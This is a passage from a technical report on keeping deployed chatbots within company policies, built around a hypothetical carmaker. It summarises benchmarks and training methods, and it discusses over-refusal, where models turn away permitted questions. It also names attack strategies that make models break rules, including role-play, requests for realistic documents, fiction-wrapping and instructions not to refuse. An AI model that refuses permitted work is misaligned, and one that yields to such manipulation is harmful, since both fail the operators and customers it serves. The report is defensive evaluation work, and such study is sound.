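Only the first row counts as success. By the judge's verdicts, just 11% of replies to denied queries and 25% of replies to denied edge queries broke a rule. Choi and colleagues interpret the second row as the models failing to recognise forbidden questions. They also tried a looser metric that accepted every refusal, even if the reply broke a rule, and it raised the scores by less than one percentage point. Accepting every reply that followed the policy would have raised the scores to 89% for denied queries and 75% for denied edge queries.

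Those higher figures are probably inflated, because the judge's published instructions include the company's policies and the assistant's reply but not the customer's question. If the parent asked whether the Vertex was safer than the Trail and the assistant replied "Yes, by quite a long way", the judge would not flag the reply.

A second analysis of the failures is inconclusive. GPT-5-mini sorted the failed replies to denied edge queries into three types: direct violations, refusals followed by the forbidden content, and replies that helped indirectly. None of these types covered harmless redirections, although the main judge had found no violation in about 72% of these replies.

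A company should therefore record whether each reply broke a rule and whether it was a refusal. The judge also needs to see the question.

### Prompts, examples and filters

Choi and colleagues tried three remedies that require no training. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Remedy | Allowed | Allowed edge | Denied | Denied edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
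| Stronger instruction to refuse | 99.0 | 92.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 98.1 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Filter on incoming questions | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |

Telling the five models more firmly to refuse had almost no effect, and seven of their ten scores on forbidden questions fell slightly. Worked examples helped most models enforce the policy but lowered Gemma's score on denied edge queries from 18.6% to 12.2%.

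The filter, GPT-4.1 Nano, decided whether each question could reach the assistant. It raised scores on plain denied queries to about 97% for every model, partly because a blocked question presumably counts as an explicit refusal. But it cut scores on allowed edge queries to about 36%, so almost two-thirds of them failed. Choi and colleagues write that the filter also raised scores on denied edge queries above 96%, but their table shows 54 to 61%.

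Among the other filters, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 85% of denied edge queries but let through only 28% of allowed ones. Gemma 3 4B let through 61% of allowed edge queries but blocked only 14% of denied ones. None of the three filters reliably told allowed edge queries from denied ones.

### Training on seven organisations and testing on an eighth

Choi and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it, on 4,121 questions and compliant replies from seven of the organisations. They then tested the models on the eighth, a telecoms company. According to their appendix, they used SFT with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The training used no rejected answers, so the experiment does not test DPO.

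Scores on denied edge queries rose from 0 to 60.5% for Qwen and 62.2% for Gemma. Both models also improved on allowed edge queries, by 4 and 7 percentage points. The only decline was Gemma's drop from 100% to 87% on plain allowed queries, a difference of four questions out of 30.

This result is promising, but it has two complications. First, the training replies had all passed COMPASS's own scoring, so every reply to a forbidden question was an explicit refusal. Some of the gain may come from models learning to word their replies the way the metric rewards. Second, the training data contained nothing about the telecoms company, so the models must have relied on its rules in the prompt. They learned to follow a written policy more strictly, which is different from learning one company's policy well enough to leave it out of the prompt. For AutoVia, following a written policy may be the more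 useful skill, because it would still work if the rules changed.

### Questions that several rules govern

COMPASS builds each query around one rule, but a customer's question can involve several. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) examined 1,000 exchanges from an unnamed company's chatbots. Almost half involved more than one rule, and the chatbots got 29.0% of these wrong, compared with 9.4% of those involving only one.

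The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, therefore built COPAL, a benchmark of 900 questions that each require an assistant to apply several rules at once. The questions cover 30 invented companies with 882 rules between them. Each question comes with a "handling contract" that lists what the reply must include and must avoid. A reply counts as wrong if it omits anything required or includes anything forbidden.

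AutoVia's contract for the question about the Trail might look like this:

- **Must include:** the Vertex's published safety rating
- **Must avoid:** any claim about how the Vertex compares with the Trail, and any of the Trail's ratings or faults

Under this contract, a flat refusal fails because it omits the Vertex's rating. The polite redirection passes, although COMPASS might mark it as a failure. Contracts are therefore a better fit for rules like AutoVia's, where the best reply answers part of the question.

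Nine models from late 2025 and 2026 got 33.1% of the questions wrong on average. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 15.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest, at 49.3%. Seven of the nine models did worst on questions that required the assistant to check something before helping, such as a customer's identity before discussing a booking. Questions with one permitted part and one forbidden part, like the one about the Trail, were somewhat easier.

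Liu and colleagues also split the questions into simpler ones that each involved a single rule. Five models got 2.4 to 4.2% of the simpler questions wrong, compared with 15.9 to 49.3% of the original ones. Length does not explain the gap, since the shortest and longest quarters of the original questions had similar error rates. Questions that touched several rules without bringing them into conflict had an error rate of only 1.3%. The models seem to have difficulty working out how the rules limit one another.

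The questions were designed to target likely mistakes, so the 33.1% does not estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Two test models got 31.9% of questions wrong with the full method, but only 4.0% when the question-writing model got the list of policies without guidance on targeting likely mistakes. The benchmark also found problems in real products, with three US municipal chatbots failing 44 of 90 questions based on their cities' public policies.

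### How reliable are the judges?

Language models judged most of these replies, so the scores depend partly on the judge. Liu and colleagues had people label 200 replies from COPAL and compared several judges with them:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Bad replies caught | Good replies wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the whole policy | 56.5% | 26.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the contract | 80.5% | 69.6% | 4.7% |
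| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 72.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 90.8% of its failing verdicts were right; 86.1% caught | 11.8% |

When Gemini 3 Flash judged replies using the whole policy instead of a contract, it missed almost three-quarters of the bad ones. COMPASS also gives its judge the whole policy, though it uses a different model and simpler questions.

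Judges that agree with people about equally often can still give very different results. Gemini 3 Flash with the contract and GPT-5.5 had similar agreement rates, but Gemini missed many bad replies and GPT-5.5 rejected many good ones. On a sample of 300 questions, the measured error rate ranged from 33% with Gemini 3 Flash to 70% with GPT-5.5. The ranking of the nine models changed much less from judge to judge. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two models but not to measure how often either one breaks the rules.

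A company can correct for a judge's known errors. If the judge catches a share *c* of bad replies and wrongly fails a share *f* of good ones, then

true error rate ≈ (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For COPAL's main judge, this gives (0.331 − 0.047) / (0.696 − 0.047), or about 44%. A majority vote of five judges on the 300-question sample gave a similar figure, 42.6%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all replies as on the 200 that people checked.

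COMPASS reports better agreement. One expert labelled replies from the city government's assistant and agreed with the judge on 95.7% of refusals, 95.4% of overall scores and 89.7% of verdicts on whether a reply followed the policy. The last figure matters most to a company. Three experts also checked the model's labels for the telecoms company's edge queries and agreed with about 90% of them. If roughly one label in ten is doubtful, small differences between high scores mean little.

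Deciding whether a user's request breaks a rule can be as hard as deciding whether a model's reply does. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 225 requests covering nine rules for a technology company. Models had to name the rule a request broke or recognise that the request was compliant. The best of six open models was right 55% of the time, and it wrongly flagged almost half of the compliant requests, many of which shared words or subject matter with a rule. Better guidance may help, as *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment with Policy Reasoning Traces* reports that generated step-by-step reasoning about a policy improved models' judgements of compliance with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

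### Public tests of over-refusal

Most public tests of over-refusal concern universal harms. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can look unsafe. Some use a word that also has a harmless meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process. Others ask about video games, historical events or fictional characters' private details. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

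For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger set by having a language model rewrite toxic prompts as safe ones. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, and their verdicts were 93% accurate, compared with 94% for human experts. The set has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models refused them. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

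Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, which covers 44 categories, by having one model write prompts that looked harmful while another tried to tell whether they were. They kept only prompts that at least one model refused, and people checked the 1,100 test prompts. Each reply is scored as a refusal, full compliance, or partial help that leaves out the risky part. Llama 3.1 405B fully complied with 56% of the prompts, but 75% of its replies were at least partly helpful.

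Leading models now do too well on XSTest for it to distinguish between them. In 2024, Cui and colleagues noted that Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public test sets, and describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated. FalseReject is harder. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one group of models refused on average 12% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 40% of those in FalseReject.

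None of the three tests covers a company's own topics, and they can penalise correct behaviour. AutoVia's full policy in COMPASS forbids topics unrelated to cars, so the assistant should decline to explain how to kill a Python process, but XSTest would count that as over-refusal. The company should therefore run XSTest without its own system prompt, to check whether training has damaged the provider's layer. Even then, a model that has learned to discuss only cars may refuse a question legitimately because it is off topic.

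The definition of refusal also affects the results. Röttger and colleagues count a reply as a full refusal if it offers only alternatives, as when a model suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. By that standard, the redirection about the Trail is a refusal, while COMPASS might count it as an answer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, reports a refusal rate of 30.2% or 47.3% for the same replies, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

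The method of counting refusals also affects the measured rate. On XSTest, human reviewers found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of the safe prompts. The figure was 48.4% when refusals were counted by searching for stock refusal phrases, and 36% when GPT-4 was the judge. The phrase search also counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". A safety classifier is a worse choice, because it looks for harmful content and a needless refusal contains none. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than a phrase search did.

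### A before-and-after test for AutoVia

Suppose AutoVia writes 200 allowed edge queries, such as the one about the Vertex and the Summit, and 200 denied edge queries. It writes a contract for each and keeps all of them out of training. It then sends every query, using the same settings, to the original model with the policy in its prompt and to the trained model as customers would use it. The judge sees each question, its contract and the reply, but not which model wrote the reply. Long conversations need a separate test.

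The original model refuses 10 of the 200 allowed edge queries, or 5%, and the trained model refuses 24, or 12%. The 95% confidence intervals are 2.7 to 9.0% before training and 8.2 to 17.2% after, using Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages.

These intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the rise is due to chance. Both models answered the same queries, so it is more informative to count the queries on which they differed. Suppose both models refused 7 queries, only the original refused 3, and only the trained model refused 17. Call the last two numbers *a* and *b*, and the total number of queries *n*. The change in the refusal rate, with its approximate 95% interval, is

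(*b* − *a*)/*n* ± 1.96 √[*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)²/*n*] / *n*

This is a rise of 7 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 11.3. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

The interval would be wider if the queries were variations on a few basic questions, as many of COMPASS's are. With five versions of each of 40 questions, and a correlation of 0.3 between versions, the variance would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the interval would run from 0.7 to 13.3 points.

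People at AutoVia should read the 20 replies where the verdict changed before relying on these numbers, since the judge may have counted a polite opening as a refusal. The 17 new refusals may also have a common cause, such as the phrase "which is better".

Suppose violations on the denied edge queries also fell from 60 to 20 (30% to 10%). Whether this justifies the extra refusals depends on how often customers ask each type of question. If AutoVia gets 500 allowed edge queries and 50 denied edge queries a day, the trained model would prevent about 10 forbidden comparisons a day and turn away about 35 more legitimate customers.

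AutoVia should decide before the test how large a rise in refusals it will accept. With a limit of 3 percentage points, it should release the new model only if the whole interval lies below 3. Here the interval reaches 11.3, so AutoVia should keep the original model, add training pairs in which the assistant helpfully compares AutoVia's own cars, and train again.

The next test needs new queries, because the old ones have now influenced the training data, and it needs more of them. Even if the refusal rate did not change, 20 differing verdicts out of 200 would give an interval of about 4.4 points either way, too wide to rule out a 3-point rise. At the same rate of disagreement, AutoVia would need at least 430 queries, and about twice as many for a good chance of approving a model that really is no worse.

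## Studies of change: policy drift and rewritten rules

AutoVia's before-and-after test uses single questions to compare two models under one policy. Such a test can miss policy drift, which can happen within a conversation, after further training or when the rules change.

### Drift within a conversation

*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well six models keep to company policies as a conversation goes on. The Nvidia researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for invented assistants in 30 industries. They kept only prohibitions that a judge can check from the conversation, which left 1,100 rules. A ban on giving medical advice without a doctor's authorisation, for example, would not qualify, because the judge can't see whether a doctor has agreed.

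They tested each model in three ways with the policy in its system prompt. In the single-message test, the user openly asked for something forbidden. In the scripted test, the user asked two to four permitted questions and then a forbidden one on a related topic. In the adversarial test, one language model planned how to get the tested model to break a rule, and another carried out the plan, adapting to each reply. This test used up to five strategies for each rule and up to seven user messages per conversation. The table also shows how the models handled single messages without the policy in the system prompt.

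| Model | Single message, no policy | Single message | Scripted conversation | Adversarial conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

In the scripted test by Varshney and colleagues, only Llama 3.1 8B did worse in conversations than in reply to single messages, and four of the six models did slightly better. This test doesn't support their conclusion that models break rules more often in conversations. The failures in conversations came from persistent pressure rather than from a few extra messages.

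The adversarial figures also use a different unit, since a rule counts as broken if any of the five strategies succeeded. If the strategies succeeded independently, GPT-4o's 25.1% would mean that about 6% of conversations led to a violation, and Qwen3-8B's 84.4% would mean about 31%. Those rates are still far higher than in the scripted test. The judge adds some uncertainty, because its agreement with people on a small sample of GPT-4o's adversarial conversations had a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.73 between two people.

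The single-message rates are lower than the share of rule-breaking replies in COMPASS, partly because this judge counted only explicit violations. Including borderline violations would raise the rates to between 1.2% and 12.4%.

None of the models had been trained on the policy it was supposed to follow, so the study didn't test whether trained-in rules hold up better than prompted ones. The models are also much weaker than current ones. But the strategies that worked best against GPT-4o, which included role-play and requests for realistic documents, are worth copying in a test. A customer might ask AutoVia's assistant to play a motoring journalist reviewing the Trail, or to draft a sales leaflet for a dealer whose customers are choosing between the two cars. An ordinary safety filter is unlikely to help, since the one in the study flagged at most 0.4% of replies to the single messages as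 unsafe.

To detect this drift, AutoVia can ask the same forbidden question at different points in a conversation, such as messages 1, 10, 20 and 40, with ordinary questions about cars in between. If violations rise with the message number, length is the problem. In a separate set of conversations, the user should apply pressure, so that the company can distinguish its effect from that of length. Varshney and colleagues did not test permitted questions, but both sets should include them, because an assistant that has just declined three comparisons may start declining everything.

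### How later training weakens earlier training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues, who suggested it happens because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where later training can easily change the model's behaviour again. The paper also cites work by Ung and colleagues, in which safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when it came first.

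A company preparing its first release can therefore teach the task first and the policy last. Updates make this order harder to keep, because they add new skills after the policy. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of research on repeated training, argues that developers should measure forgetting over the whole sequence of training rounds instead of one round at a time. Established methods for preventing forgetting may not be enough. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), these methods aim to preserve a model's performance on earlier tasks, not its alignment.

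The best-known of these methods, replay, mixes some of the old training data into the new. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't replay the provider's safety training, because providers rarely publish that data.

### GR-SAP: safety examples from the model itself

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model generate substitute data before the new training starts. Their method has four steps:

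1. The model gets a prompt stating that it once refused a request on a certain subject, such as theft or privacy, and asking it to repeat the request. Fang and colleagues generate 512 requests for each of 38 subjects.
2. Filters remove near-duplicates, requests that stray from the subject, and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable.
3. The model answers the remaining requests. A filter model, WildGuard, flags unsafe answers, and the original model replaces each of these with a refusal.
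4. The safety examples make up 10% of the data for the new task. Where there are enough of them, half are requests that the model first answered unsafely.

A typical run on school mathematics used about 717 safety examples out of 7,168. Generating and checking the data took about 13 minutes on one processor.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, two tests of language understanding and a set of medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on four safety tests, averaged over the five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, which the researchers mixed in at the same 10% rate for comparison.

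| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

Fine-tuning on harmless task data made all four models less safe, and some changes were larger than the averages. On WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.5% to 22.9% during training on mathematics. With GR-SAP, every model was safer after fine-tuning than before. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than one percentage point, although Mistral lost about four points on the medical questions and nine on one of the language tests.

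The BeaverTails results are a reason not to add a dataset just because it has "safety" in its name. Fang and colleagues removed the answers labelled unsafe, but three of the models still became much less safe when the remaining answers were mixed into the task data than when they were trained on task data alone.

Only OLMo 2's developers have published their model's original safety data, which allowed a direct comparison. Replaying that data gave 0.6% unsafe answers, about the same as the 0.5% with GR-SAP's generated data. The generated data also resembled the original more closely than the public datasets did.

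For Llama, however, most of the benefit came from correcting the generated answers rather than replaying them. After training with the raw generated data, 5.9% of its answers were unsafe, only slightly below the 6.3% with no safety data. Dropping the unsafe examples reduced the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals reduced it to 0.6%. Replay can only preserve a model's existing behavior, including any gaps in its safety training, so the corrections make GR-SAP partly new safety training.

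This could lead to over-refusal, and Fang and colleagues report no test for it. Their examples of harmful requests that Llama accepted include one to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request legitimate, but the method trains the model to refuse it.

More replay was not always better. After mathematics training, Llama's answers on WildJailbreak were unsafe 8.1% of the time when safety examples made up 30% of the data, compared with 0.9% of the time when they made up 10%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another possible cause is that there were too few corrected answers to make up half of the larger share. A company should test several shares instead of assuming that 10% is right.

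### Protecting both layers

Training AutoVia's competitor rule into a finished model may weaken the provider's refusals of dangerous requests, and the model can also forget the rule itself. AutoVia doesn't have the provider's data, so it could use GR-SAP to generate safety examples from the original model and add them to its own training examples. These examples suit SFT. If AutoVia uses DPO, it can either include them through an extra SFT term in the loss or find a violating answer to pair with each one.

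Later, AutoVia teaches the assistant to book service appointments, which may weaken the competitor rule. This time the company has the original training data, so it can replay its own checked pairs. With 5,000 booking examples, a 10% share would be about 556 examples. Some should be questions the assistant is allowed to answer, such as the one about the Vertex and the Summit, to prevent over-refusal. The mixture still needs GR-SAP's examples, because booking data can weaken the provider's layer too.

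If a test shows the damage has already happened, further training can repair some of it, but *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found that repeated rounds of damage and repair left lasting effects. AutoVia would be safer returning to the last good version of the model and repeating the booking training with replay.

### When the rule itself changes

Replay is the wrong remedy after a policy change because it preserves the old rule, and writing a new dataset is slow and expensive. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing the old answer pairs. In its method, TRACE, a language model judges both answers in every pair against the new policy.

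When a policy changes, some answers that used to comply may now break it. Swapping the labels in those pairs can fail, because the old violating answer may break the new policy too. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the mistaken assumption that swapping is enough the "False Dichotomy Problem".

Suppose AutoVia's old rules banned any mention of a competitor's faults. The new version requires the assistant to answer questions about competitors' recalls from the regulator's notices, but still forbids comparisons. Three old pairs would then need different treatment:

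| Question | Old compliant answer | Old violating answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has Corvane recalled the Trail?" | "I can't discuss other makers' cars." | "Yes, the regulator lists a brake recall." | Reverse |
| "Does the Trail's recall matter?" | "I can't discuss other makers' cars." | "Yes, you'd be safer in a Vertex." | Reject both |
| "Is your Vertex safer than the Trail?" | Gives only the Vertex's rating | "The Vertex is the safer choice." | Keep |

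In the second pair, the refusal breaks the new rule requiring an answer, and the other reply breaks the old rule against comparisons. Swapping the labels would train the assistant to tell customers that the Vertex is safer.

TRACE keeps every pair whose old compliant answer still complies, even if the other answer now complies too. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides that such a pair no longer contains a preference to learn. Keeping these pairs can prevent a relaxed rule from changing the model's answers. If AutoVia's new policy said only that the assistant *may* mention recalls, "I can't discuss other makers' cars" would still comply, so TRACE would keep the pair and hold the model to its old refusal. To avoid this, AutoVia would have to write the permission as a duty to answer, or instruct the judge to count needless refusals as violations.

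The method also needs the original pairs, and it can train the model only on the questions they contain. A company that used self-distillation, as in PolicyAlign, could instead put the new policy in the teacher's prompt and train again.

### The losses in TRACE

TRACE uses a different loss for each action. As before, p is the model in training, q is the reference model, and c and v are the old compliant and violating answers. The reference model is now the one trained on the old policy. Let

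h(y) = log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

be the change in an answer's log-probability since retraining began.

For a reversed pair, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the answers swapped, so that the old violating answer becomes more likely relative to the old compliant one:

L = −log σ(β[h(v) − h(c)])

When both answers are wrong, the loss pushes each of them down separately:

L = −log σ(−βh(c)) − log σ(−βh(v))

For a kept pair, the loss is the KL divergence between the reference model's and the new model's predictions at each token of the old compliant answer. This loss keeps the new model close to its earlier behaviour.

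The loss for rejecting both answers gives the model no example of a good answer, so the lost probability could move to any other answer, as with displacement in DPO. Sen Sharma and colleagues offer an optional step in which a stronger model writes a new answer that complies with the policy. The model is then trained to prefer this answer to the previously compliant one. For AutoVia, the new answer might name the recall and where to find the notice, without mentioning the Vertex.

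TRACE also gives more weight to pairs that seem to matter most. It first computes g, the direction in which a small sample of relabelled pairs would move the model's weights. It then computes the direction gᵢ for each conflicting pair and multiplies the two:

wᵢ = max(0, g · gᵢ)

A pair that pulls in the same direction as the sample gets a high weight, and one that pulls the opposite way gets none. After scaling the weights to add up to one, TRACE minimises

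Σ wᵢLᵢ + α Σ KL

where the first sum covers the reversed and rejected pairs, the second covers the kept pairs, and α sets how strongly the kept pairs hold the model back. This is the form in *TRACE* (2026), the project page for the conference version. The first version of the paper had printed a total that applied the weights only to rejected pairs.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the full method reached 70.7% agreement with the new policy. Agreement fell to 58.1% without the sorting and to 62.8% without the weights. Removing the KL term raised agreement to 71.5% but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1.

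### How close TRACE comes to full retraining

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with two datasets. One was PKU-SafeRLHF, with a new policy that added exceptions, such as for educational and therapeutic answers. The other was a synthetic dataset in which they changed two of four rules. They replaced a ban on personal attacks with an instruction to give blunt criticism when asked, and extended a ban on medical advice to cover any discussion of alternative medicine.

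In the first version, from November 2025, 70.2% of TRACE's answers on the synthetic dataset agreed with the new policy. The baseline, an unlearning method called U2A that only makes selected bad answers less likely, reached 54.7%. Full retraining scored 100% in Sen Sharma and colleagues' table, so their description of TRACE's result as "near-oracle" is overstated.

The conference version has different figures. Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) now put full retraining at 73.8%, TRACE at 70.2% and U2A at 55.8%. The earlier 100% was probably an assumed ceiling and not a measurement. On the new numbers, TRACE comes close to full retraining and makes up 80% of the gap between U2A and retraining. (The project page gives 81.8% for this, but that figure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred TRACE to U2A.)

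The other results are less favourable. In the first version, annotators preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on the synthetic dataset. TRACE was also easier to subvert than full retraining. When the researchers wrapped forbidden requests in fiction, the attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against full retraining. When they told the models not to refuse, the rates were 19.7%, 21.3% and 12.8%. "Near-oracle" is therefore a fair description of TRACE's agreement on ordinary questions, but not of the quality of its answers or their resistance to these attacks. Even by the agreement score, about three answers in ten broke the new policy.

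The test has some weaknesses. The first version describes the human evaluation as moving a model from the new policy back to the old one, yet annotators chose the answer that best followed the new policy. One of these descriptions is presumably a mistake. In the conference code, GPT-4o sorts the pairs, relabels them for the full-retraining model and marks the final answers. If GPT-4o applies a rule wrongly, both models can learn the error and have it marked as correct.

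Random label errors did limited damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, agreement fell to 61.5% for TRACE and 62.4% for full retraining, both still higher than U2A with correct labels. Training on more pairs raised Llama's agreement from 55.9% with 5,000 pairs to 70.7% with 20,000. AutoVia would have far fewer pairs, but it would also be teaching a much simpler change.

TRACE's sorting may be more useful to a company than the rest of the method. AutoVia could sort a few thousand old pairs with a judge, have its lawyers check those marked for reversal or rejection, write new compliant answers where both old ones fail, and run ordinary SFT and DPO on the result. This would require more new answers than TRACE does, but it would avoid training on pairs in which both answers are bad.

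### Rules that can be switched on and off

Some researchers try to avoid retraining by making the rules an input to the model. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) introduces CoSA, in which a trained model receives a "safety config", a written description of what is allowed in a particular setting. The training method, CoSAlign, uses many synthetic configs so the model learns to adjust to whichever one it gets. The operator can then change a rule by editing the config. The paper recommends that only authorised users be able to do this, after a review.

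This resembles the COMPASS training experiment, in which two small models learned to follow a written policy more strictly. The company still has to send the policy text with each request.

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) remove the text from the prompt as well. They train a second network that reads numerical summaries of the active rules and produces a LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier. Switching a rule off hides its summary from the network, which then produces a different adapter.

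The training data teach the model what each switch does. For a question covered by a privacy rule, the original model writes one answer with all the rules in its prompt and another with the privacy rule removed. Training starts with SFT on these kinds of answers, followed by DPO. When the privacy rule is switched on, DPO treats the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, and when it is off, the labels swap.

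Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using rules on common harms. With all the rules on, 97.6% of the larger model's answers were safe, compared with 80.0% for the original model, 93.6% with the rules in the prompt and 97.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The average number of tokens was 577, down from about 2,080 with the rules in the prompt. Having a separate model for every combination of *n* rules would require 2ⁿ models, or 256 for eight rules, although few companies need every combination.

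The switches also worked, though imperfectly, for pairs of rules that had never been off together in training. Switching off the rules on misinformation and privacy reduced the larger model's explicit reasoning about them by 77% and 52%, and hardly changed its reasoning about sexual content. Switching off the rules on privacy and sexual content instead increased its reasoning about misinformation by 34%, although the misinformation rule was still on.

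Switching a rule off also only partly removed its effect. When the larger model was trained with SFT alone, 90.9% of its answers were still safe with the relevant rule off, compared with 80.0% for the original model. The original model already refuses some harmful requests, such as those involving violence. A switch can remove at most what this training added, so it can't relax the provider's own rules.

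Switchable rules could be convenient for a company that works in several countries. AutoVia might use the same model to allow comparisons in one market and forbid them in another. But the experiments only switched familiar rules on and off, so they offer little evidence that the method would handle the new recall rule without more training. They also measured safety but not over-refusal.

### A monitoring routine for AutoVia

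AutoVia can detect all three forms of drift with one set of test questions, as long as each question is tied to a rule. Every rule gets a number and a version. The competitor rule might start as 2.0 and become 2.1 when the lawyers add recalls. Each test question lists the rules it involves and its COMPASS query type, and has a contract like those in COPAL. If results get worse, the company can see which rule has failed and in which direction.

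The set should stay the same from one release to the next. Release decisions still need a separate set of fresh questions.

Different events call for different tests:

| Event | What AutoVia runs | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| New training, such as booking appointments | All rules, plus tests of the provider's safety layer | No rule gets worse |
| A rule changes | All rules, with new expected answers for those affected | Answers under the changed rule change, and the rest stay the same |
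| The provider's model or the system prompt changes | Everything, including long conversations | The new set-up does as well as the old |
| No known change | A monthly sample of real conversations | Customers' questions still resemble the test questions |

Developers should compare each new model with both the previous release and the first approved one. If every update lowers compliance by one percentage point, six updates could each pass a test that allows a three-point drop from the previous release, even though compliance has fallen six points in total.

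If AutoVia checks 40 rules at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about two false alarms even when nothing has changed, so it should confirm an alarm with fresh questions before retraining. Small samples can also miss violations, since a rule with none in 100 independent questions could still have a true violation rate of about 3%.

Distance from the reference model can show where to look. For each test question x, the current model writes an answer y, and AutoVia calculates

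d = (1/|y|) log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Here p is the current model, q is the last approved release and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The average over many questions estimates how far p has moved from q, in nats per token. An average of 0.02 means a 100-token answer is typically about seven times as likely under p as under q.

AutoVia should calculate the average separately for each subject. After the booking training, it might find 0.15 for appointments, 0.01 for fuel economy and 0.09 for competitors. The figure for appointments is expected, but the one for competitors is suspicious because the booking data contained nothing about them. Someone should read the answers about competitors.

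The measure can't replace the compliance test, because a large distance may reflect only a friendlier tone that breaks no rule, and changing one word to "safer" can break a rule while barely affecting the average. The measure also requires access to both models' probabilities, which a hosted model may not provide. If AutoVia moves to a model that divides text into different tokens, the per-token comparison no longer works, and the company has to rely on the test questions.

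When the recall rule takes effect, AutoVia should first put it in the system prompt and run the test. If the old training still makes the assistant refuse questions about recalls, the company sorts its old pairs and retrains. It then tests the new model with and without the rule in the prompt, and removes the rule from the prompt only if the answers stay the same.

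## Reports from companies that retrained finished models

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small, and no customers depended on them. Companies have also changed the conduct of large released models, but in the best-documented cases they loosened another developer's rules instead of adding their own.

### Two retrainings of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It often refuses questions that are politically sensitive in China, or answers them with the Chinese government's view. In 2025 two American companies, Perplexity and Microsoft, retrained it to answer such questions. Both seem to have used SFT, and neither mentions DPO.

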